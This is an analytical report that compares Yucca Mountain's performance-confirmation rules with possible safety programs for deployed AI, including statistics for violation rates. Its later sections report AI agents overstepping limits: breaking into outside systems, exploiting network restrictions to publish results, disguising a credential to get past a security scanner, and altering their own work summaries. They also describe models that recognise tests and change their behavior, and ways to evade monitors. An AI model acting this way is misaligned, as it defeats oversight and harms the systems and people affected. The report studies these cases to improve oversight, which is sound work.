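The third episode began with a doubt about the paperwork behind the infiltration estimates. The estimates came from a USGS model called INFIL, which calculated a daily water balance at the surface. According to *Simulation of Net Infiltration for Modern and Potential Future Climates* (2000), the model accounted for snow, evaporation, water use by plants and runoff from one patch of ground to another. Water that drained below the roots counted as infiltration.

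In March 2005 DOE disclosed e-mails in which USGS employees who had worked on infiltration appeared to discuss making up records to satisfy quality-assurance requirements. These records show who made a measurement, when, and with what calibrated instrument. A nuclear license applicant needs them because a regulator cannot repeat every measurement and must be able to trace each one. A rainfall reading can be correct even if its recorded date is false, but the false date makes the rest of the file hard to trust.

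The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) evaluated the technical impact of the e-mails by identifying the work that might be in question and reviewing the hydrologic basis for the infiltration estimates. It then stopped using the USGS model for licensing and had Sandia National Laboratories build a new one, called MASSIF. Replacing the model took about two years. The USGS briefed the U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board on the old estimates and the e-mails in March 2007. Sandia issued its revised model report in May 2007, and DOE used the results in its June 2008 license application.

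MASSIF kept much of the earlier model's approach but left out most of the data on the site's own soils because their records were in doubt. The omitted data included soil depth, which strongly affects infiltration in a desert because thin soil holds little water within reach of plants. Sandia represented soil depth with a statistical distribution. It took its measurements of how water moves through soil from the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, where the geology is completely different. Tyler observes that soil depth would not have been difficult to measure again.

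The new model generally gave higher infiltration estimates than the old one. Sandia then applied a statistical fitting procedure that brought the results closer to earlier estimates. Internal DOE reviewers said the work did not give a technically credible picture of how infiltration varied across the mountain. The Review Board considered the modeling approach sound but found that the statistical adjustment lacked "a strong technical basis". Both sets of reviewers objected mainly to the lack of field data.

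DOE had good reason to replace the work, because an opponent could have used the e-mails against every result that depended on it. But DOE replaced local data that had doubtful records with well-documented data from distant sites. The final agreement with earlier estimates is weak support for either model, because the fitting had moved the new results toward the old ones. An independent check would have kept MASSIF's higher figures until someone had measured the soils again.

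This episode tested DOE's willingness to act on a problem more than it tested the agency's hydrology. DOE changed the model but kept the conclusion, and the uncertainty about the infiltration rate may have grown. Performance confirmation has to compare readings over a century, so it depends on knowing how each one was made. A later team might not be able to repeat a measurement once tunneling has dried the rock.

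### Hot brine from dust

DOE had long expected that a hot package would stay dry. The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board doubted this, because deliquescent salts in dust could form a brine even on a very hot surface. The dust would come from outside air that fans had blown through the drifts before closure. The Board's *Technical Advancements and Issues Associated with the Permanent Disposal of High-Activity Wastes* (2011) lists the possible combination of high temperatures and concentrated brines as an issue for the packages.

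Only certain salts could cause the problem. A drift in unsaturated rock stays at about the air pressure of the surrounding mountain, which limits how humid hot air can get:

highest possible relative humidity = air pressure ÷ pressure at which water vapor condenses at that temperature

At the repository's elevation, relative humidity cannot exceed about 44 percent at 120°C, 18 percent at 150°C and 9 percent at 180°C. Ordinary table salt needs roughly 75 percent humidity to form a brine, so it would stay dry on any package much hotter than 105°C. Calcium chloride and some mixtures of nitrates and chlorides can form brines in far drier air. Whether a hot package could get wet therefore depended mostly on which salts were in the dust.

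The Board warned DOE in 2003 that calcium chloride brines could start localized corrosion while the packages were hot. In 2004, after DOE presented more evidence on the chemistry, the Board accepted that the dust was unlikely to contain much calcium chloride. This removed the most worrying case but did not cover every mixture of salts, and the Board still included hot brines among the program's unresolved technical questions in 2011.

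DOE also answered that any brine would be too scarce to do much harm, so it left corrosion from dust out of its performance assessment. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If each square centimeter of a package collects 10 milligrams of dust, 0.5 percent of it soluble salt (the upper limit in DOE's tunnel samples), and that salt takes up its own weight in water, the resulting film is less than a thousandth of a millimeter thick. A film that thin may run out of chloride, or dry up under corrosion products, before a pit gets far into the metal.

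The calculation assumes an even film, but dust that collected in a crevice or under a support could hold much more brine than the average, and pits can form when very little metal dissolves. The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board considered slow, even corrosion predictable over long periods if the temperatures and chemistry around the package are known and good corrosion data exist, but it considered the rate of localized corrosion harder to predict. In the proceedings of the NRC's 2003 workshop, Whipple quoted the corrosion scientist Joe Payer as often saying that the uncertainty in corrosion is the uncertainty in the environment.

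The Board could only advise, so DOE decided how to treat the issue in its application. The NRC staff later found that the application met the technical requirements, and the exclusion remained in place. DOE could have avoided most of the problem by keeping the packages cooler. Its engineers had studied many ways to control the temperature, but the design it submitted still allowed drift walls to reach 200°C. In 2011 the Board recommended that future American programs at least consider thick-walled packages, which would take longer to fail whatever the brine.

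This is the only one of the four episodes in which DOE listed a test of the disputed assumption as a separate activity among the twenty, under the heading of dust buildup monitoring. DOE planned to collect the dust from ventilated drifts, but it never built them.

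## What a comparable program would require of deployed AI systems

Subpart F starts from a written safety case, which AI developers have only recently begun to write. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, sets out the company's first guidelines. They would require structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains one of the most capable models by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

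A performance confirmation program for AI would begin before release and test the written assumptions behind the safety case. The developer would need a baseline for each assumption, limits fixed before it saw the results, and tests in conditions like those of real use. It would also have to report significant differences to an outside body with the power to act.

### Claims that a measurement could contradict

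As DOE did with its parameters, an AI developer would have to pair each claim in its safety case with a measurement that could show the claim is wrong. "The agent exceeds its authorized scope in fewer than one task in 10,000" meets this requirement, but "The agent is well aligned" does not, because no single result would contradict it.

Some claims of the right kind now exist. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, which it calls subversion. It will test four claims:

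- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A single confirmed attempt would contradict the claim about internal use. But a record with no attempts would support that claim only if attempts would have been visible, so this evidence depends on the claim about detectability. DOE's groundwater samples had the same weakness.

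According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines would have a member of another team write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team would have to respond. This could help find something the modelers had left out altogether, which DOE's own reviews were unlikely to do, although the dissenter would still be a colleague of the training team.

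### Keeping the safety case current

Decades could pass between the updates that Part 63 requires of DOE's application. An AI safety case would go out of date much faster. OpenAI, for example, had planned to follow its GPT-6 Astra model with GPT-6.1 Astra about a month later.

In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic" safety cases for frontier AI. They borrowed safety performance indicators from self-driving cars, where engineers attach a measurement and a threshold to each claim in the argument. When a reading passes the threshold, engineers know which claims, and which conclusions resting on them, to re-examine. The thresholds resemble DOE's condition limits, but engineers trace a bad reading through the argument, while DOE relies mainly on a new calculation of dose.

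Developers already revise some of their documents. OpenAI has committed under European rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports under the policy it adopted in February 2026. These reports resemble an updated performance assessment more than a test program.

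Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the company would immediately start a plan to pause every affected training run if a new finding, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the safety case. Subpart F does not require DOE to stop placing waste while it evaluates a significant difference.

### Baselines and limits

Before releasing a model, a developer can predict how often it will misbehave. AI Brief (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method that OpenAI published in June 2026 and tested on about 1.3 million de-identified conversations. Its predictions of overall rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, meaning half were off by more than that. With an error of that size, if the method predicted one failure in 10,000 conversations, the true rate might be one in 6,700 or one in 15,000. OpenAI also tried the method on 120,000 internal coding sessions, simulating the model's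 use of tools so that the model could not affect live systems.

Such a prediction would make a good baseline if the developer recorded it before release and kept it afterwards, since reviewers could then compare the live data with a specific number.

Another baseline is the previous model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes press reporting that OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, including honesty about its own actions and "scope authorization". The newer model went ahead without asking the user's permission and at times turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The comparison worked here, but it could miss a gradual decline in which each model is only slightly worse than the last. Subpart F avoids this problem by requiring comparison with the original assumptions.

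OpenAI has published a few limits, mostly on how quickly people must respond. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September guidelines would make the pause automatic if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that by November OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

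These rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is stricter than DOE's procedure. But they apply to single events, so they would not catch a slow rise in minor violations, none of which set off an urgent alert. To catch that, a developer needs a limit on the rate of violations.

OpenAI does suggest numerical limits for one behavior, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers should track how often this happens and set "blocking thresholds", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, but the company has not published a value. In *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, critics on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, object to this habit. They want companies to publish their criteria before deciding whether a model meets them, and they say there is almost no literature on what an adequate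 safeguard would be. DOE similarly had not written most of its test plans when it applied for its license.

### Testing under representative conditions

Section 63.134 requires DOE to monitor a representative sample of waste packages. A comparable sample for AI would have to include the kinds of tasks, tools, permissions and session lengths that users will give the model. A benchmark of ten-minute tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it works for three days.

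The sample must also cover places where the developer does not expect trouble. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to solve a test question. OpenAI then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a certain capability. By November, it was monitoring most internal and external deployments, including every internal deployment that used tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

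Monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that it used about 20 percent as much as the activity it covered. Sampling a fraction of tasks would take less, and if the developer chose the tasks at random, it could still give a good estimate of how often a common failure occurs. However, it would miss most cases of a rare failure.

A developer also has to know how much its monitor misses. Just as DOE planned to check its instruments, a developer could stage violations and count how many the monitor catches. Joint guidance from three US agencies, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, recommends that both people and AI systems attack the monitors this way. It also suggests planting canaries, decoy resources that no agent should touch during its task.

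### Reporting differences as well as harm

DOE must report significant differences between its measurements and its design assumptions even if nobody has been hurt, whereas AI laws mostly require a report after something has gone badly wrong.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, major property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers sets reporting deadlines and adds monitoring after release. The Act also requires post-market monitoring of high-risk systems, such as some that screen job applicants. This requirement is closer to performance confirmation because providers must collect performance data throughout a system's life, but the EU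 has postponed its high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in effect since January 1, 2026, according to TensorFeed. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring outside a test, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much of the California law but shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours.

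Suppose a developer expected an agent to exceed its scope once in 100,000 tasks and found that it did so once in 5,000, with no serious damage. The actual rate would be twenty times the rate assumed in the safety case. Subpart F's logic would require the developer to report this. These laws probably would not, unless the violations also met one of the definitions of an incident.

OpenAI's disclosures go further in one respect. Since September 16, 2026, it has had a framework for publishing reports of unexpected model behavior, including problems it has not fully solved. Any employee can flag a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In one of the first six reports, OpenAI found 27 instances of an unreleased model altering the summaries it used to continue its own work.

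That number cannot be compared with a limit without knowing how many tasks it came from. Twenty-seven instances in 30,000 tasks would be a rate nine times a limit of one in 10,000, while 27 in 10 million would be far below it. OpenAI warned that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs.

Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials had known and kept quiet. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. DOE could have given the same kind of answer about a wet alcove if it had narrowly read the disputed word "significant" in section 63.132(d).

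In voluntary guidance dated October 16, the US agencies ask developers to share near-misses as well as incidents, which would produce much better data on small deviations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the guidance uses "SI" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

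### An outside body that can act

No US agency has the kind of power over a frontier model that the NRC had over the repository. Lehane said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 9, 2026) that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements.

Among AI regulators, the European Commission comes closest to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's role. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, demand information and evaluate models itself. If necessary, the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. California can seek penalties in court for violations of its AI law but cannot use that law to halt a model.

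OpenAI's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist could each veto a training run under the September guidelines. These vetoes are real checks, but all three work for the company that wants to train the model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, and auditors would have enough access to verify the safety case.

OpenAI gives the outside assessors more access than the public, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. It may publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of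 assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

| Element | EU rules for general-purpose models | California and New York laws | OpenAI's own program | US agencies' voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written claims | Yes, in a report on each model | Partly, in published summaries | Yes for training runs, under guidelines it is still putting in place | Partly, as a defined scope for each agent |
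| Baseline | Partly, as risk estimates | No | Partly, from predictions and earlier models | No |
| Limits fixed in advance | Partly, at levels the developer chooses | Partly, at levels the developer chooses | Partly, for urgent alerts | Partly, as shutdown policies |
| Representative conditions | Partly, through monitoring after release | No | Partly, through monitoring of most deployments | Partly, for training and evaluation |
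| Duty to report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | None beyond the law; publishes some cases | None |
| Outside body that can act | Yes | Penalties only | No; assessors can report | No |
| Start before release | Yes | Partly, with a report due by release | Yes | Yes |

Most of the cells marked "partly" concern the middle of the process, where a developer compares live measurements with a value it recorded earlier. The gaps between legal and voluntary coverage are also uneven. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with California and EU law, applies to models it has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, to address the risk that a model might get around oversight. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November OpenAI added a safety review at each step from research to internal use to public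 release.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety case claims that an agent exceeds its authorized scope in fewer than one task in 10,000. The developer first needs to define a violation. It could adapt the US agencies' term "control incident", which covers significant, uninstructed actions by the agent that compromise the operator's limits on the task or means of oversight. The developer would still have to decide what counts as significant and what counts as one task.

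If the true violation rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n tasks is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If violations occur at a rate of one in 10,000 tasks, the chance of completing 30,000 tasks without one is about 5 percent. So 30,000 tasks without a violation would support a claim, at the 95 percent confidence level, that the rate is below one in 10,000. In general, after n tasks without a violation, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of the 120,000 coding sessions in OpenAI's simulation study contained a violation, they would support a limit of one in 40,000.

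Finding a few violations does not necessarily sink the claim, but it raises the number of tasks needed:

| Violations found | Tasks needed to support the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The developer would have to choose the number of tasks before the test. If it planned 30,000, found one violation and then added tasks until the results met the table's requirement for 95 percent confidence, its real confidence would be lower.

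An agent that only just meets the claim is unlikely to pass the test. If the true rate were one in 20,000, half the claimed limit, the agent would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 clean tasks. At one in 100,000, the chance would be 74 percent. To have a good chance of passing, a developer therefore needs an agent much better than its claim, or a much longer test.

If the monitor catches only 80 percent of violations, the developer needs 37,500 clean tasks instead of 30,000. The developer also needs more of them if the tasks are too similar. For example, 30,000 small variations on 300 basic tasks may provide little more evidence than 300 independent tasks, which would support a limit of only about one in 100.

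After release, the developer needs a condition limit. Suppose the agent performs 100,000 tasks a week, earlier tests predicted one violation per 100,000 tasks, and the safety case allows up to ten violations a week. If the prediction held, a limit of four violations a week would produce a false alarm in about 2 percent of weeks, or about once a year. If the true rate rose to ten a week, the count would reach the limit in 99 percent of weeks. At five a week, it would do so in about 73 percent.

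The developer could choose a looser limit, as DOE could. Sixteen violations in a week would be the first result to contradict the claim itself at the 95 percent level. With the limit there, an agent running at five times its predicted rate would almost never trigger a review. Both numbers are useful if they lead to different actions:

| Violations in a week | What the count shows | Action |
|---|---|---|
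| 0 to 3 | Consistent with the baseline | Log and review each case |
| 4 to 15 | Probably worse than predicted, though the claim may still hold | Notify the outside body within a day; require human approval for outside tools; find the cause |
| 16 or more | The claim is probably false | Pause the agent and revise the safety case |

A single serious violation, such as breaking into another company's system, should be enough to trigger a pause. Before restarting, the developer would need the changed system to complete at least 30,000 new tasks without a violation, since the old results came from a different system.

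Rates alone cannot support claims about rare disasters. By the same arithmetic, the developer would need 30 million tasks without severe harm, or nearly six years at this volume, to show that an agent causes such harm in fewer than one task in 10 million.

### OpenAI's pause and restart

OpenAI has already had a deviation of this kind, though without the numbers. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods, which employees had been using under monitoring and with limited access. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured.

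In one case, a model was instructed to post its results only to an internal channel, but it followed conflicting instructions from a public project instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its network restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and used it to publish the results. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because each could look acceptable while the sequence produced a result nobody would have approved.

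OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

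Limited, monitored use of the real system is the strongest part of this record, and it revealed what the tests had missed. The evidence for the restart is weaker. OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying the same failures it had used to build them, much as DOE might have widened a range to fit an unexpected drip and then checked the new range against that drip. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behavior in the replay, so a session without trouble might mean only that the model had not attempted that behavior again.

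The severity judgments matter too. One of the misses that OpenAI rated low was a session in which the model logged into other machines without good reason and tried but failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. That could well count as a violation under the definition in the worked example.

OpenAI does not give a failure rate or a limit set in advance, and does not indicate that anyone outside the company reviewed the decision. It reported seeing no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since the restart, but without the number of sessions, readers cannot tell whether that supports a rate of one in 100 or one in 100,000. Readers learned of the pause only after OpenAI had ended it.

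OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers must start with limited access and be ready to roll back. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of its frontier launches before resigning, thinks the company relies on this approach too heavily. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to The Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, and asked for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

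DOE would also have learned from surprises during operation, but only after the NRC had accepted its safety case, and while it could still retrieve the waste. OpenAI could withdraw its model but could not undo everything the model had done. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but several other participants in the project had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

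## How far the comparison with AI systems holds

AI developers, like DOE, rely on assumptions they have not fully checked, so a program modeled on Subpart F has an obvious appeal. Whether it would protect anyone depends on five premises:

1. The safety claim covers conditions that nobody can test beforehand.
2. Developers can test some of the assumptions behind the claim early.
3. If an assumption is wrong, evidence of the error will appear before the harm does.
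4. Someone will then be able and willing to act.
5. That person can reverse the deployment.

A developer that could finish all its testing before release would not need a continuing program. For a developer that cannot, the program prevents harm only when the other four premises all hold. If each held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the program would prevent harm about 41 percent of the time.

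### Published comparisons with nuclear regulation

Most comparisons of AI with nuclear technology are about weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. Most concern the first years of the atomic age, rivalry between states, or international bodies. A newer and more optimistic group deals with domestic safety regulation. One proposal is "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Under another, developers would decide ahead of time which events they will have to report.

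Critics of the nuclear analogy for AI mostly attack the comparison with weapons control. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, think the parallel distorts the debate about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the analogy conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology, and points out that smugglers have moved advanced chips into China despite tight controls. These objections mostly do not apply to Subpart F, which checks a safety claim and does not restrict who may own a technology.

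AI's generality does matter in another way, because a repository has one purpose and one site, whereas people use a general model for purposes its developer never listed. A developer could limit its safety claim to a particular use. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, drafted a safety case for a hypothetical robot at a nuclear site. They reported that the British nuclear industry does not regard AI as mature enough to fit its conservative approach easily, but they thought a safety case was possible, partly because such a robot works in a well-constrained environment.

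Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who used to assess the safety of nuclear plants, objects to a different part of the comparison. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (Khlaaf, 2023) criticizes analogies that rest on the unproven risk that human-level AI will emerge from current language models. Nuclear licensing is laborious. According to DailyAI, she has described thousands of documents that certify a plant's safety down to the details of each component, and planning, licensing and building a reactor can take ten years or more.

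A language model has no components of this kind. DOE could make separate claims about the rock, the shields and the packages, but nobody can certify a model's billions of numerical settings one at a time. The closest equivalents to DOE's barriers are outside the model, such as a monitor, restricted network access or a person who approves risky actions. A program based on Subpart F would probably work better for these safeguards than for the model.

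Specialists in the nuclear sector are also cautious. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) finds that work on safety cases for frontier AI leaves questions unanswered, and says the certainty that nuclear applications require will probably be hard to reach. But according to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts have published principles for AI in nuclear applications that call for assurance throughout a system's life and for safety documents that evolve. The NRC has therefore accepted continuing assurance for AI, at least inside nuclear facilities.

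### Conditions that nobody can test beforehand

Few people dispute this premise for a repository. After the 2004 court ruling on Yucca Mountain, a contributor to Physics Today's *Yucca Mountain nuclear waste containment standard a hot topic* argued that geoscience cannot predict a repository's performance with confidence over 100,000 years or more. *Challenges in Uncertainty and the Science of Nuclear Waste Disposal* recalls that a National Academy of Sciences board had earlier warned of the "scientific trap" of encouraging the public to expect such certainty.

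The best reply is that some of the evidence already exists in nature. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Final thoughts* (2025), researchers have used natural systems of geologic age to extrapolate how waste materials will behave. They can also predict which minerals will form as waste glass corrodes and trap much of the radioactive material it releases. This evidence helps with glass and rock, but Alloy 22 has existed for only a few decades.

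An AI developer seems to be in a much better position, because the conditions in which its model will be used already exist. It can give the model to a few users and read the results the next day. Scientific American's *Scientists Voice Concerns about Yucca Mountain Repository* observes that engineers normally improve a new technology by operating it and fixing what breaks, which waste disposal does not allow.

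This kind of testing still misses rare failures and new abilities. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI paper behind the Deployment Simulation method, points out that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing even one is about 10 percent. If the model then handled 50 million conversations a week, about five of them would contain such a failure.

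The premise therefore holds for AI, but for a different reason. DOE could not test conditions that lay centuries ahead, but it had time before they arose, whereas a rare failure of an AI system could happen on the first day of use.

### What early tests can support

DOE could extrapolate from its furnace tests because a known equation links the speed of a chemical change to temperature. An AI developer can accelerate a test by running thousands of short sessions or by choosing prompts likely to cause trouble, but there is no known equation for converting the results into a failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 one-hour sessions. If every hour carries the same risk, a 100-hour session has about a 10 percent chance of a violation. If the hourly risk grows by 5 percent each hour, perhaps because the agent loses track of its instructions, the chance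 is about 93 percent, and the one-hour tests can't show which case applies.

Developers can fit curves to past models instead. As one comparison, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating scores on difficult prompts to real failure rates in earlier GPT-5 models, then used it to predict the rates for GPT-5.4. Their own method, which has the new model write the next reply to the opening of a real conversation and counts the failures, worked better in six of nine categories. In the categories where it could be compared with the difficult prompts, it predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time for failures whose frequency changed by at least half, against 54 percent for the prompts.

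A stronger baseline was to assume that each failure would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. The simulation beat this baseline in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall, partly because failure rates in many categories were similar in the two models. But the baseline cannot predict a sudden change in a failure's rate, which is the kind of change a safety program most needs to catch.

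The simulation also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, a behavior called "calculator hacking". The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimated that without those differences the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. DOE faced a similar risk whenever it applied results from a tank of salt solution to a package in a drift.

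An advantage of AI tests is that a researcher can restart the same conversation thousands of times, while DOE could never measure the same undisturbed rock twice. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues restored the code as it had stood at the time and had another model imitate the tools' responses. A model acting as judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without these measures and 49.5 percent of the time with all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

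Results for AI systems go out of date quickly, however. The study covers four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every two to three months. Alloy 22, by contrast, would have been the same material throughout a century of testing. Developers have to gather evidence again for each AI model unless they can show that the old results still apply.

This limits how low a failure rate a developer can establish. If an agent performs 100,000 tasks a week and the developer replaces it after 13 weeks, it completes 1.3 million tasks. Even a perfect record would support, at 95 percent confidence, only a claim that it fails less than once in about 430,000 tasks. A claim of less than one failure in 10,000 tasks requires 30,000 tasks without a failure, which the agent could complete in about two days, so frequent replacement has little effect on modest claims.

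### Tests that a model can recognize

Subpart F requires DOE to monitor waste packages in representative surroundings. A piece of Alloy 22 corrodes the same way whether or not anyone plans to weigh it, but a language model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. The tester's presence can therefore make an AI system's surroundings unrepresentative.

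*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records into tests and real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three companies that keep their models closed, the newest model scored highest in its family. Because the study asked the models directly, the scores measure how well a model can detect a test when prompted, not how often it considers the question unprompted.

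The laboratory Neo Research found that Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, like American models, could tell when someone was evaluating them (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). They had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

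Ordinary tests are easy for a model to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of every type of traditional test as a test, but also 5.4 percent of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a name like "solution.py" made the tests recognizable. The simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones.

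A model's ability to recognize a test matters mainly if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that special training cut models' covert rule-breaking from about 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The researchers also showed that awareness of being tested reduced rule-breaking, so some of the improvement may appear only in tests, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo and OpenAI, likewise wrote in 2026 that awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. But a study by Knecht and colleagues, summarized in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that models' behavior changed little when they remarked that they were in a test.

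OpenAI's most direct comparison is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compares how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a long task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the usual fear, that models behave better in tests than in real use.

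The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, it succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen checked this by changing what they told the models. Announcing a test made no significant difference, but stating the correct or the wrong purpose moved the results a long way in opposite directions. They caution that their tests matched real cases only approximately.

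A more recent result fits the usual fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an environment built to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when a line at the start of the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the environment was an artificial trap, so neither of Fable 5.2's rates predicts how often it would cheat when working for a customer. Four days earlier, peralice had published the opposite finding about older models.

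Developers do not always publish how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal signals linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of another model because that model mentioned being tested so often.

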